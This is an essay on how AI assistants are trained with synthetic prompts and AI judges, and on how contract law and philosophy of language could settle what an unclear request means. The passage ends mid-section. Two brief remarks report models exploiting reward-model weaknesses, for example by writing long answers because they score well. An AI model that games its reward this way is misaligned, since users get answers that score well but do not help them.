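# Training AI assistants to satisfy a reasonable requester when no one made the request

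## How models are trained on requests nobody made

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude starts out as a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. At that point it can continue a sentence but does not reliably do what people ask. Developers then put it through a second phase, post-training, in which it answers many requests. This phase makes answers that score well more likely and those that score badly less likely.

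People used to do most of the work of writing these requests and scoring the answers, but models now do much of it. A request that a model writes for training is called a synthetic prompt. A prompt generator is the model that writes such prompts, together with the procedure around it, and an AI judge is a model that scores or compares the answers. *J-Zero* (2026) describes an extreme case in which no person writes the requests or reads the answers. Models act as challenger, solver and judge, and the system starts with no data.

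For many tasks, it makes no difference that nobody made the request. A made-up equation has the same solution whoever sets it. For other tasks, a good answer depends on what the person wanted. Suppose someone pastes in a 200-word email and types "Make this email shorter". They may want a light trim that removes a few padded phrases, a three-sentence version for a manager who reads mail on a phone, or a one-line summary for a team chat. Each result would annoy a person who wanted one of the others. When a request has a requester, meaning a person the answer should serve, the result that person wanted is the requester's true intent. A prompt generator can produce the same instruction and email, but then there is no requester and so no true intent.

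### From prompt to reward

Training on a synthetic prompt takes four steps. The generator writes the request, and often the conversation leading up to it. The model being trained, or a set of other models, writes several answers, which differ because language models choose their words partly at random. An AI judge compares or scores the answers against written criteria. The training procedure then uses those comparisons or scores to adjust the model being trained.

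The judge can compare two replies. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) used a model to write conversations turn by turn, each ending in two candidate replies, and kept 105,005 of these conversations for helpfulness training. A separate model, Qwen-3-32B, then compared the two replies in each conversation, voting 32 times per pair. This kind of comparison produces a preference pair, which is a prompt with two answers, one marked as better.

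Preference pairs often do their work through a reward model, a second model that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. Developers fit it so that the better answer in each pair tends to get the higher number. The standard formula turns the gap between two rewards into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards for two answers to the same prompt. If the rewards are equal, the probability that A is preferred is 50%. It rises to 73% if A is one point ahead and 88% if A is two points ahead. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it so that the formula assigns high probability to the preferences in the data. The reward model can then score any number of new answers, and the assistant is trained to write answers that score higher. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, uses the same formula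 without a separate reward model. It replaces each reward with a measure of how much more likely the assistant is to write that answer than it was when this training began.

The reward in this formula depends only on the prompt and the answer, not on the requester, so the three-sentence email gets the same reward whatever different requesters might have wanted. If the judge prefers it to the light trim in 73% of such pairs, the reward model learns to score it one point higher, and training pushes the assistant towards three sentences for everybody.

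A judge can also score answers one at a time, and those scores can train the assistant directly. The judge then usually works from a rubric, a short written statement of what a good answer must do or avoid. In the experiments of *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a small model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and a larger one scored each answer after reading the user's message, the answer and a rubric. Such methods compare each score with the average for all the answers to the same prompt. If the judge gives the light trim 0.4, the one-line summary 0.6 and the three-sentence version 0.8, the average is 0.6. Training then makes the three-sentence version more likely and the light trim less likely, and the summary's likelihood stays about the same. Reinforcement learning on such scores, or on answers that a program can check, is now a standard stage of post-training, according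 to *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026).

OpenAI has published a clear example of a rubric, though it is for testing models, not training them. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a prompt in which a developer has told the assistant to reply only with a single haiku, and a user then asks for three to choose from. Under the rubric, one haiku complies and anything else fails. Models helped draft the prompts and rubrics, people reviewed them, and GPT-5 Thinking grades each answer from 1 to 7. The rubric settles the conflict between the developer's instruction and the user's request before grading begins. A rubric for the email would also have to settle its conflict in advance. "No more than three sentences" is easy to grade, but whoever writes that criterion must first decide what the request meant.

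### When raters guessed at a customer's intent

Earlier training also involved guessing what people wanted. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Most of the prompts came from customers, who had typed them into a web page for trying out OpenAI's models. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's outputs, four to nine for each prompt. OpenAI used their rankings on some 33,000 prompts to train the reward model. It asked the contractors to infer as best they could what the writer of each prompt had intended, and to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear.

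Ouyang and colleagues recognized that the labelers were not the customers and might misunderstand what a customer wanted from a prompt. Labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which is respectable for work of this kind, but two labelers can agree and still both be wrong about what the customer wanted.

A labeler who misjudges a real customer's request is wrong about what someone wanted. A customer who wanted one line for a team chat could, in principle, have corrected the labeler. Without a customer, it is unclear what would count as a mistake. When an AI judge prefers the three-sentence version of an email that a generator made up, no fact about a sender makes that verdict correct or incorrect. Some generators do work from an invented persona, but the persona is only more text that a person or model decided on, and the judge never sees it unless the developers pass it along.

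The two practices overlap somewhat. Labelers made up prompts for the first InstructGPT models, so those requests had human authors but nobody waiting for an answer. Developers also reuse old messages from real people. *From Preference Data to Personalization* took its 30,823 prompts from two public collections that also record which answers people preferred, but its training runs used only the prompts. Like the 2022 labeler, a judge reading one of these messages can misread the person who wrote it, and that person is no longer there to correct it.

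### Who writes and who judges in open training recipes

Most developers publish little about their training data. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, publishes nearly all of its own, and *Olmo 3* (2025), its report on a family of open models, has enough detail for a rough count of where the requests came from. The table covers the version built for everyday chat. WildChat, a public collection of conversations between real users and a chatbot, is the main source in its training data of requests from people who wanted something.

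| Training stage | Prompts | Listed under WildChat | Where the verdict comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of sample answers | 2,152,112 | 302,406 (14%) | No verdict; the model copies the answers |
| Preference pairs | 259,922 | 30,248 (12%) | An AI judge for about half, a fixed rule for the rest |
| Reinforcement learning | 171,950 | 18,761 (11%) | Programs for maths, code and exact instructions; an AI judge for chat |

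*Olmo 3* sorts prompts by dataset rather than by author, and several of the other datasets contain questions that people wrote. But models wrote a large share of the prompts. In the first stage, about 255,000 are maths and programming problems that a model wrote to suit an invented persona. Another 200,000 or so are conversations about using software tools in which OpenAI's models wrote everything, including the user's requests. Together, there are about 50% more of these than WildChat prompts. The lack of a requester matters little for a maths problem, but it matters more in conversation, where people send follow-ups like "Make this email shorter". Models wrote some of the follow-ups too. In 5,000 of the preference pairs, a model extended an existing prompt by writing the user's later messages.

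*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) divides its preference pairs into three groups. For about 125,000 of them, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compared four answers from different models, and the best and the worst became the pair. Another 125,000 were labeled without any person or model reading the answers or considering what the requester meant. The answer from a large model counted as better and the answer from a very small one as worse, on the reasoning that the large model is better overall. The last 10,000, which are multi-turn conversations, follow much the same rule.

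In the reinforcement-learning stage, Qwen3 32B judges answers in open-ended chat and scores each one between 0 and 1. The judge instructions printed in *Olmo 3* list helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, creativity, a suitable level of detail and respect for the user's explicit constraints. All three versions of the email meet the only explicit constraint, "shorter". The choice between them therefore depends on helpfulness, but the instructions don't specify who should be helped. For part of the chat data, GPT-4.1 had first rewritten the material for clarity and extracted a reference answer. If the original was ambiguous, GPT-4.1 may have settled its meaning before Qwen3 32B judged any answers.

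A newer method combines real and simulated users in a single conversation. For the chat data in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA took opening messages from WildChat and a similar collection, had a model called GLM-5 write several replies, and used an AI judge to pick the best. GLM-5 then played the user in later turns, following a list of strategies such as asking for clarification or challenging an assumption. During reinforcement learning, NVIDIA's judge applies specific principles if the developers supply them and general standards of helpfulness and quality otherwise. Those principles could include a rule about vague requests. NVIDIA also found that more capable models are better at exploiting weaknesses in the reward model, so even a small error in how the reward model interprets a common request could do disproportionate damage.

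Human opinion still influences these systems. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA trained the judge partly on comparisons that people had made, including votes from a public site where users rate chatbots. Those people shaped the judge's general standards, but they never saw the prompts behind the responses it later judges. Other judges are further removed from human opinion, such as those in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), which learn from preference labels that another model supplied.

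### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, relies more on written principles. Its *Claude's Constitution* (2023) says that contractors used to compare two responses and choose the better one, for instance the more helpful or the more harmless. The company objected that this work could expose people to disturbing text and took a lot of time and money, and that contractors would struggle to keep up as responses grew in number and complexity. Its alternative, Constitutional AI, has two phases. The model first learns to criticise and revise its own answers using a list of principles. In the second phase, reinforcement learning, an AI model picks the more harmless of two answers, using one principle from the list each time.

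Harm is comparatively easy to judge without a requester, since instructions for a crime are harmful whoever asked for them. One principle on the 2023 list favours the response that makes the fewest unsupported assumptions about the user. It comes between a rule against implying a human life history and a rule against giving medical advice, and no principle on the list specifically addresses vague requests. The principle about assumptions gives little help with the email, because even the light trim, which looks cautious, assumes that the sender wanted to keep nearly everything.

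In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list with a long constitution that explains the reasons behind its aims. According to Anthropic, Claude now uses the document more broadly, to construct synthetic conversations, write responses that fit the constitution's values, and rank possible responses. Anthropic can use all of these to train later versions, though it does not say what share of its training data comes from this source. The constitution's aims include real helpfulness as well as safety and good ethics, and ranking two responses by helpfulness requires some view of what the user wanted, even in synthetic conversations where Claude wrote the user's part.

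### What should the judge take the request to mean?

Written criteria usually assume that a real person made the request. *J-Zero* includes instructions for a judge that checks training data, and the criteria for advice requests include usefulness and specificity to the person's "actual situation". But a synthetic request has no situation beyond its own words. Developers could have the judge skip unclear prompts, as OpenAI's labelers did, but then the assistant would get no practice on the requests where it is hardest to understand what people want. If developers gave the judge no guidance, it would still rate some responses above others, based on preferences left over from its own training that nobody chose.

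If no one sent the request "Make this email shorter", there are three main ways to decide what a good answer would be. The first is a reasonable-requester standard, under which an answer is good if it serves what a reasonable person sending those words would have meant. Contract law and theories of conventional meaning use similar rules for words whose author's private purpose is unknown or irrelevant. In its simplest form, the standard gives a single-requester target, with one typical sender and so one best reading of "shorter". The second is to replace the judge with a real-user signal, which consists of the ratings, corrections, rephrasings and continued use of people who sent such a request and had to work with the reply. The third is a distributional target, which imagines many possible senders instead of one. It weights each purpose, such as a light trim, three sentences or a one-line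 summary, by its probability and rewards the answer that does best across all of them.

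## The argument from contract law for a reasonable requester

In a typical contract dispute, two people agreed on some words and later disagree about what they meant. Under the objective theory of contract, a judge holds each party to what a reasonable person would have taken their words to mean, whatever the party privately intended. This rule seems well suited to a request that a model wrote, because it gives the words a meaning without looking for an intention behind them. But judges developed it for disputes between real people, and applying it to synthetic prompts extends it well beyond anything they had in mind.

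### A farm, a fighter jet and two ships

In December 1952, W. O. Lucy offered A. H. Zehmer $50,000 for his farm while the two were drinking at Zehmer's restaurant in Virginia. Zehmer wrote out an agreement to sell on the back of a restaurant check, and he and his wife signed it. He later testified that he had only been trying to make Lucy admit he didn't have the money, and that he had whispered to his wife that it was a joke. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), the Supreme Court of Appeals of Virginia ruled that the Zehmers had to sell the farm.

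The judges doubted that Zehmer had been joking. The two men had discussed the deal for about forty minutes, and Zehmer had rewritten the paper to say "we" instead of "I" so that his wife could sign. But the judges added that a joke would have made no difference, because Lucy believed the sale was serious and had good reason to. Zehmer's private intention would have mattered only if Lucy had known about it.

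The same test can go against the person who took the words seriously. In the mid-1990s, a Pepsi commercial for a points scheme showed a teenager landing a Harrier fighter jet at school, with a caption pricing it at 7,000,000 points. Customers could buy points for ten cents each. John Leonard raised about $700,000, sent in a check and demanded the jet, which cost roughly $23 million. In *Leonard v. Pepsico, Inc* (1999), the US District Court for the Southern District of New York ruled for Pepsi. Judge Kimba Wood held that the commercial was an ordinary advertisement and not an offer, and that in any case no reasonable person could have thought it offered a jet. She noted that the pilot wore no helmet, that the jet landed next to a bicycle rack, and that the price was too good to be true. In 2000 the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the decision for much the same reasons.

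Leonard had asked for evidence of how Pepsi's staff expected viewers to take the commercial and how other viewers had responded to it. Wood refused both requests, reasoning that Pepsi's intent was irrelevant and that Leonard's reading would be no more reasonable if other people had shared it. Wood also turned down a jury that would include young and adventurous people like Leonard. Critics who think "reasonable" often means whatever seems normal to the judge would not be surprised by that refusal. On Wood's approach, the judge finds the reasonable reading by examining the words and their setting, not by counting how many people share it.

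Sometimes the words and their setting don't favor any one reading. In *Raffles v. Wichelhaus* (1864), in England's Court of Exchequer, a merchant had sold 125 bales of cotton "to arrive ex Peerless from Bombay". Two ships called Peerless sailed from Bombay that season, one in October and one in December. The buyers said they had meant the October ship and refused the cotton that came on the December one. The court ruled for the buyers in a single sentence and gave no reasons. Lawyers usually explain the result by saying that the two sides never agreed on the same ship, so there was no contract. The buyers' lawyer was making that argument when the judges stopped him.

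### Whose meaning prevails

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and lawyers, set out the modern American rule in section 201 of its Restatement (Second) of Contracts, which Open Casebook's *Interpretation* reprints. If both parties gave the words the same meaning, that meaning governs. If their meanings differed, one party's meaning governs in either of two situations:

- that party did not know of the other's different meaning, and the other knew theirs;
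- that party had no reason to know of the other's different meaning, and the other had reason to know theirs.

Otherwise neither party's meaning binds the other, even if that leaves them with no contract.

This is less strictly objective than the language of the farm case suggests, because a meaning both parties share overrides the ordinary one. In one of the Restatement's illustrations, a builder is to be paid a set price per square yard of "concrete surface" in a bridge deck. If both sides understood the phrase to mean only the top surface, that is what it means, even if a stranger would read it differently.

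A North Carolina case in the same casebook, *Joyner v. Adams* (1987), shows why it matters what each side knew. A developer had to develop every lot on a site by a deadline or pay extra rent going back several years. The landlord thought this meant having buildings at least ready to go up, while the developer thought subdividing the lots and preparing them for building was enough. The trial judge found that they had meant different things and awarded the landlord $93,695.75, on the principle that unclear wording counts against whoever drafted it. The appeal judges sent the case back because the trial judge had not determined whether either side knew, or had reason to know, what the other meant.

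Section 201 therefore settles whose meaning prevails when two people misunderstand each other. A synthetic prompt has no requester whose meaning can be compared with the assistant's, so the section does not literally apply. "Reason to know" is still a useful test, though, because a judge can assess what the assistant had reason to know from the prompt. This matters when the generator writes the prompt from an invented persona. Suppose the persona is a manager who wants one line for a team chat, but the prompt contains only the email and "Make this email shorter". If the developers show the persona to the AI judge and the judge marks down a three-sentence version, the judge is holding the assistant to a purpose it had no reason to know. That would be like letting Zehmer's whisper to his wife decide the sale. If an earlier message in the conversation mentions the team chat, the judge can fairly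 require one line.

Judges can often find a reasonable reading without any evidence of intent. In another illustration from the Open Casebook extracts, a manufacturer owes a royalty of 50 cents per thousand feet of pipe for output of up to five million feet a year, and 30 cents per thousand "for an output of over 5,000,000 feet". Under a literal reading, a manufacturer who made four million feet would owe $2,000 and one who made six million would owe $1,800. The sensible reading applies the lower rate only to the excess, so the bigger producer owes $2,800. An AI judge could reason the same way about a prompt that a model wrote. The prompt "Make this email shorter" is harder because all three versions are sensible.

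### Why courts set private intent aside

Private intent is hard to prove because, as Rane (2024) notes in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, people in a dispute often change their minds, lie, or obscure what they originally meant. Most people mean roughly what their words suggest, so the reasonable reading is a good substitute for evidence that a court can't get. In a contract case, that evidence would concern an actual intent, since Zehmer either was or was not joking. A synthetic prompt has no requester whose intent could be proved, so the difficulty of proving intent is not a reason to use the reasonable reading there.

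Other people also rely on what they hear. Within two days of the deal, Lucy had arranged for a brother to provide half the money and had hired a lawyer to check the title. Rane gives another example, from 1907, in which an employee threatened to quit unless his contract was renewed. The company's president told him to go ahead and not to worry, so he stayed, and the company later fired him. The court held that the president's words had renewed the contract, whatever he had meant by them. Both listeners changed their plans because of what someone said, but nobody does so because of a synthetic prompt or is waiting to send the shortened email.

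The objective theory also gives speakers a reason to be clear, since they are held to what a reasonable listener takes them to mean. Pepsi later raised the price of the jet in its commercial to 700,000,000 points and added the words "Just Kidding", though Wood thought it might only have wanted to discourage frivolous lawsuits. A prompt generator faces no consequences when an assistant misreads its request. Developers could train it to write more clearly, but the assistant would then get less practice with requests like "Make this email shorter", which real users will keep typing.

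### Defaults for future users

All three reasons fail if the question is what this particular prompt meant. But developers use the prompt to train the assistant for later requests. Each verdict slightly changes what the assistant will do when somebody types similar words, and that person will want something. They may forward the shortened email without rereading it, and they can learn to add "in one line" next time. A developer who chooses how the judge reads "shorter" is therefore more like a legislature making a rule for future cases than a court settling a past dispute.

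Contract lawyers call this kind of rule a default rule, meaning that it fills a gap in an agreement unless the parties say otherwise. Under section 204 of the Restatement, also in the Open Casebook extracts, a court supplies a reasonable term when the parties have left out an essential one. If they named no price for goods, the buyer owes a reasonable price, and if they set no delivery date, the seller has a reasonable time. The official comments distinguish this from interpretation, because the parties may never have thought about the missing point, in which case searching for what they meant is useless. Section 204 describes the email better than section 201 does, because "shorter" doesn't specify a length, and many people who type it have none in mind until they see a draft.

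A court can't choose a default just by respecting what the parties agreed to. *Democratic Defaults* (Stone, 2026) cites the legal scholar Richard Craswell's argument that theories based on the morality of promising don't determine how to fill gaps in a contract. Aiming to do what the user asked has the same limit. If a user asks for a shorter email, that aim rules out a longer one but doesn't settle whether the email should be three sentences or one.

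The economists' answer owes most to Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner's influential 1989 article on default rules, which distinguished two ways of choosing a default. A majoritarian default is the term most parties would have chosen, so most of them don't need to write it down. A penalty default is a term at least one party would not want, meant to make that party speak up and reveal information. American sales law has both kinds. If a contract leaves out the price, courts supply a reasonable one, but if it leaves out the quantity, they generally will not enforce it, because the parties can easily state how many they want and a court would struggle to guess.

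For the email, a majoritarian default is whichever version most senders would want. Suppose that out of 100 future users, 50 want three sentences, 30 want a light trim and 20 want one line. If the assistant always writes three sentences, half are satisfied at once and the other half have to write back. The closest thing to a penalty default is for the assistant to ask "How short?" and wait for an answer. All 100 users then have to send a second message, including the 50 who would have been happy with three sentences.

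The choice depends on how costly a wrong guess is. Let p be the share of users whom the default satisfies, w the cost to a user of a wrong guess, and q the cost of answering a question. Asking is better when

(1 − p) × w > q

When p is 50%, asking is worthwhile only if a wrong guess is more than twice as bad as having to answer the question. A user who is going to read the draft anyway can easily correct a wrong guess by typing "not that short", so the assistant should usually guess. If the assistant is going to send the email itself, it should ask, because a wrong guess may be impossible to take back.

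Penalty defaults are justified in fewer cases in chat than in contract law. Ayres and Gertner were interested in people who stay silent because they benefit from it. For example, a customer whose losses from a late delivery would be unusually large may not say so for fear that the carrier will charge more. Someone who wants a shorter email has nothing to gain by hiding the length they want. A penalty default also works best on people who know the rule in advance, and few users know what their assistant has learned to do with vague requests. An assistant asked to shorten an email can get much of the benefit more easily by writing the three-sentence version and offering a lighter cut.

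Thinking in terms of defaults saves the reasonable-requester standard, but it also changes what "reasonable" means. A majoritarian default depends on what most senders want, which is close to the evidence that Wood excluded from the fighter-jet case. The comments on section 204 are not purely majoritarian either. They advise courts to settle points the parties did not agree on by following community standards of fairness and policy, instead of imagining what the parties would have bargained for. Rane similarly notes that the average person may occasionally text while driving, but the reasonable person does not. The popular answer and the fair answer will rarely differ on the length of an email, but they may well differ when someone asks for "a good review of this restaurant" and most people who type that would happily accept an invented visit. A developer who adopts the standard has to decide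 whether the judge should look for the popular answer or the fair one.

Courts face this choice when they interpret standard-form consumer contracts, the closest legal analogy to a synthetic prompt. Companies often copy the terms from older contracts, and customers don't read them. Hoffman's *Consumers' Unreasonable Textual Expectations* describes the audience for such a text as "fictive". Under the American Law Institute's Restatement of Consumer Contracts, courts should read an ambiguous standard term so that it meets the consumer's reasonable expectations. The comments tie those expectations to how consumers in that kind of transaction ordinarily behave and see things, so the question is partly factual. Hoffman worries that judges don't have the facts and will fall back on their own sense of what is right. An AI judge whose instructions mention only "helpfulness" is in much the same position.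 It needs either evidence about the people who send such requests or a good estimate of what they want.

### Prompts with no reading fit to train on

Hoffman discusses a proposal by two law professors, Omri Ben-Shahar and Lior Strahilevitz, to interpret disputed contract wording by survey. A court would show the wording to a sample of consumers and adopt an interpretation if a large enough majority chose it. If no interpretation clearly won, the court would declare the term inherently ambiguous, and whichever side had the burden of proving a particular meaning would lose. Hoffman doubts that courts would take this up, because surveys are expensive and people would be responding to snippets without the commercial setting that gives them meaning. But the proposal provides an outcome for wording that has no best reading, which most training pipelines don't.

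We can draw the same lesson from *Raffles*. Suppose a generator writes "Send the report to Alex" for an assistant whose address book contains two people called Alex, with nothing to show which one the user means. A judge that rewards sending it to the first Alex teaches the assistant to guess, and the guess is useless or harmful to anyone who meant the second. By contrast, someone who says "Make this email shorter" and wants a light trim can still make some use of a three-sentence version, and can fix it with a second request. So a request is unfit for training on any single reading when the words favor no reading over the others and an answer to one reading is useless under the rest.

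In the cotton case, the judges could let the buyers keep their money and the seller keep the cotton. Developers can do something similar by dropping the prompt, but then the assistant never learns to handle the two Alexes. A better solution is to keep the prompt and reward the assistant more for noticing the ambiguity and asking about it than for any guess.

Developers can roughly identify such prompts from an AI judge's votes. When a judge votes 32 times on a pair of replies, as in *Human or Synthetic?*, a 17 to 15 split is very weak evidence that either reply is better, yet a pipeline that records only the winner treats it the same as a 32 to 0 vote. Developers could set a minimum margin, as the survey proposal does, and handle close cases separately. However, the margin would reflect only the judge's uncertainty. A judge biased toward short answers might vote 32 to 0 on a request that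 divides real users evenly, and a judge might split its votes simply because two replies are equally good.

The rule that unclear words are read against their drafter is useful here too. The court in *Joyner v. Adams*, the dispute over building lots in the Open Casebook selection, explained that the drafter is more likely to have foreseen the problem and may even have left the words obscure on purpose. It refused to apply the rule because both sides were experienced, had equal bargaining power, and had gone over the clause together. A synthetic prompt is a much clearer case for the rule, since the developer's generator chose every word without input from the model in training. By analogy, vagueness should count against the prompt, and a grader should not mark an answer down for following one reasonable reading instead of another. The analogy does not support reading a real user's vague request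 against the user, because courts mostly apply the rule to protect the weaker party, and in a chat with a company's assistant that is the user.

### How AI researchers have used these ideas

Rane comes closest to proposing a reasonable-requester standard. Rane wants AI researchers to adopt the reasonable person as an explicit goal, and discusses the farm, the fighter jet and the two ships along with cases from accident law and criminal law. But Rane is mostly concerned with how people should interpret what an AI system says. From the farm case, Rane concludes that the hidden workings of a chatbot matter less than how a reasonable person would understand its words, and cites a Canadian tribunal that held an airline responsible for false information from its chatbot. A judge scoring answers to "Make this email shorter" has the opposite problem, because the person is the speaker and the model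 is the listener. Rane touches on this problem with the fighter jet, doubting whether the models of 2024 would have recognized the joke and suggesting that researchers work towards models that would. Experiments are needed to find out whether an AI judge can now recognize a reasonable reading.

Rane asks whether a reading could be reasonable if only one person in a hundred would share it, and leaves the question open. Rane also describes a Nevada trial judge who told jurors that proof beyond reasonable doubt stood at about seven and a half on a scale of ten. The state's supreme court reversed the decision because it considered the concept inherently qualitative. Rane likewise thinks that nobody can neatly quantify reasonable behavior in advance for every context. This matters for training, which needs a number in the end. A judge scoring responses in training could work out in words what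 a reasonable sender would have meant before giving a score, which would at least leave a record of the reading it chose.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys a wider field, the use of legal rules, methods and concepts to design AI systems. Some of this work uses courts' methods of interpreting statutes to interpret unclear instructions from developers, such as the principles in Anthropic's constitution. Those methods could help an AI judge whose rubric is vague. But this work applies them to the words of people who make the rules, and they would need some adapting to settle what a user meant by "shorter".

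*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stańczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) treats the whole of alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, as a problem of incomplete contracts. It builds on earlier work by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield. In this account, a user or developer is the principal, the model is the agent, and the contract pairs what the model does with the reward it receives. No one can write a reward that covers every situation, so the contract always has gaps that a model can exploit. For instance, it may learn to write long answers because they score well, even when they don't help.

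To fill the gaps, Stańczak and colleagues draw on the norms and institutions that help people manage incomplete contracts. They give the example of a model that recommends a bar for the evening in a region that prohibits alcohol. The user never mentioned the local rules, but a sensible person would have taken them into account, much as a court supplies a missing term from community standards. However, the gap they analyze is in the reward, and they offer no rule for choosing between acceptable readings of a user's words. They also present the objection that talk of contracts makes a political question look technical. On that view, the important question is who gets to fill a gap, and the public should help decide what models aim for. The objection also applies to defaults, because a developer's choice of what "shorter" means affects everyone who types the word without saying more.

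## The argument from conventional meaning

The contract-law rule assumes that words have a meaning a reasonable listener can find, but philosophers of language disagree about where that meaning comes from. If it comes from the speaker's intention, a request that a model wrote for training may mean nothing. If it comes from the shared practice of the language's speakers, the request means the same thing no matter who wrote it, and an AI judge can apply that meaning without a requester. Shared practice is the better foundation for a reasonable-requester standard, but a trainer needs to know much more than what the words conventionally mean.

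### Meaning as intention

The British philosopher Paul Grice made the best-known case that meaning depends on the speaker's intentions. *Meaning* (Grice, 1957) begins by separating two uses of the word "mean". Spots mean measles only if the patient has measles, but three rings on a bus bell can mean that the bus is full even if the conductor is mistaken and there are seats left. Words have this second kind of meaning, which Grice wanted to explain.

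A speaker means something only if the audience recognizes what the speaker is trying to do and that recognition helps produce the effect. A murderer who drops another man's handkerchief at the scene wants the detective to suspect its owner, but the handkerchief does not mean that the owner did it. Grice compared showing a husband a photograph of another man being too familiar with his wife with drawing him a picture of it. The photograph would make him suspicious even if he found it by accident, but the drawing works only if he takes it as an attempt to tell him something, so only the drawing means anything. The same applies to requests. A policeman who waves at a car to stop it means something by the wave, while one who stops it by standing in its way does not.

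On Grice's account, what people mean is narrower than what they want. He counted only the effect a speaker intends to produce by being understood, and left out any further effects the speaker intends. Someone may type "Make this email shorter" so that a busy manager will read it, but that purpose is not part of what they mean. Someone who wants one line, but knows that nothing in the request would let the assistant see that, can hardly have meant one line. Grice's theory and contract law therefore both imply that a persona the assistant can't see should not count.

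A synthetic prompt has no speaker, so nobody meant anything by it in this basic sense. But Grice also allowed for timeless meaning, the meaning words have in general. As a first attempt, he suggested that it consists of what "people" intend to bring about by using the words, though he admitted that "people" was vague. His closest example to the training case is a traffic light. A red light means that traffic must stop, though it would be odd to say that anyone at the city council meant this by one particular change of the lights. Grice thought the meaning still depended somehow on somebody's intentions. Likewise, developers set up a prompt generator to produce text that reads as requests, but none of them meant anything by one particular "Make this email shorter".

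Grice also said that listeners presume a speaker intends what the words normally convey, unless they have a good reason to think otherwise. If the words could convey two things, listeners look for the one that fits the situation. When a man shouts "pump" at a fire, for example, they assume he doesn't want a bicycle pump. An AI judge can follow both rules using only the prompt. Asking speakers what they meant doesn't always help. Grice noticed that a philosopher who explains an unclear passage in his own work may be deciding how to take it rather than remembering what he meant. Someone who typed "shorter" with no length in mind is probably also deciding when they have to say which version they meant.

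### Meaning as convention

The American philosopher David Lewis defined a convention as a regularity that people keep up because they expect one another to, even though another would also have worked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of driving on the left, which prevents head-on collisions as long as everyone does it. Lewis treated a language as a pairing of sentences with the conditions that would make them true. People speak that language if, by convention, they try to say only what is true in it and trust others to do the same.

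This seems to leave out sentences that nobody uses, and Lewis (1992) pointed out in *Meaning Without Use* that nearly all sentences are unused. English has infinitely many sentences, and all but a finite number are more than a million words long. Nobody can be truthful or untruthful in a sentence that nobody utters, so the convention can't directly fix what such a sentence means. Lewis had once tried to solve this problem with probabilities, reasoning that hearing even a very improbable sentence would be some evidence that it was true. He gave this up because anyone who heard a million-word sentence would assume that the speaker was trying to win a bet or hold up a vote.

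Lewis's final answer was that we extrapolate: the sentences people use fix the rules of the language, and those rules fix the meanings of the sentences they don't use. A skeptic can invent rules that match English wherever people use it but differ elsewhere, for example by making every expression with more than forty occurrences of "cabbage" mean that God is great. Lewis replied that people easily tell such "bent" rules from straight ones, and that extrapolating means continuing with the straight ones.

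For Lewis, a sentence can have a meaning without a speaker, so even a strange 2,000-word synthetic prompt that nobody would ever type has a meaning. "Make this email shorter" hardly requires extrapolation from ordinary use, since people type such things every day. Lewis sets requests and ambiguity aside in his paper to keep the theory simple. The natural way to extend it to requests is to pair each one with the conditions under which somebody has fulfilled it.

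Conditions like these leave out much of what people ordinarily understand. Someone who says that some of the guests have left suggests that others are still there, though the sentence would also be true if they had all gone. Grice later called such a suggestion an implicature. The linguist Stephen Levinson argued in *Presumptive Meanings* (2000) that many implicatures are defaults, which hearers draw from the type of sentence without knowing anything about the speaker, unless the context rules them out. One of Levinson's principles is that a plain description suggests the typical case.

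A plain request to shorten an email would then suggest a typical shortening, one that keeps the message and removes a noticeable amount. Because this default reading comes from the type of sentence, it applies equally to synthetic and real prompts. It would also determine the length if English speakers agreed on how long a shortened email should be, but they probably don't.

The philosopher Ernie Lepore and the computer scientist Matthew Stone give convention a still larger role. Their *Précis of Imagination and Convention* (2016) summarizes their book, which argues that grammar supplies many of the readings that Grice's followers attribute to the hearer's reasoning about the speaker. For example, they argue that the rules of English let "Can I have the French toast please?" be either a question about ability or a request, so the waiter doesn't have to infer the request from the question.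 They find similar rules in the links between clauses. In "Phil tickled Stanley and Liz poked him", "him" is Phil if the second clause continues the story, perhaps with Liz's revenge, and Stanley if the sentence compares two attacks on him. On their account, knowledge about the speaker only helps the hearer choose among the readings that grammar allows.

Clapp, in a review of Lepore and Stone's *Imagination and Convention*, uses charades to explain the difference between convention and intention. Four fingers laid on the forearm mean four syllables whatever the player has in mind, but a player who writhes on the floor to suggest "apocalypse" depends on the others guessing the intention. For Lepore and Stone, literal speech is like the four fingers, and the speaker needs only a basic intention to take part in the convention. A synthetic prompt has no speaker with even that intention, and nobody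 whose purposes could select a reading. If the context doesn't select one either, the judge can use their theory to list the possible readings but not to choose among them.

Clapp also doubts that grammar can supply the whole list. Someone who says "John is thirsty" may be answering a question, asking for a drink on John's behalf, or explaining why John is waving at the bartender. Clapp argues that calling the sentence ambiguous for that reason stretches the idea of ambiguity too far.

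### A poem left by waves

The literary critics Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels denied that there can be meaning without an author. In their 1982 essay "Against Theory", they imagine someone walking on a beach who finds the first stanza of Wordsworth's "A Slumber Did My Spirit Seal" in the sand. A wave then washes up and leaves the second stanza. *Against Theory, now with bots!*, an essay defending their argument, says the walker has only two kinds of explanation. Either some agent wrote the lines, perhaps the living sea or Wordsworth's ghost, or the water made the marks by accident. If it was an accident, Knapp and Michaels argued, the marks merely resemble words and mean nothing. They took the same view of computers, and held that the only real issue is whether a computer can have intentions.

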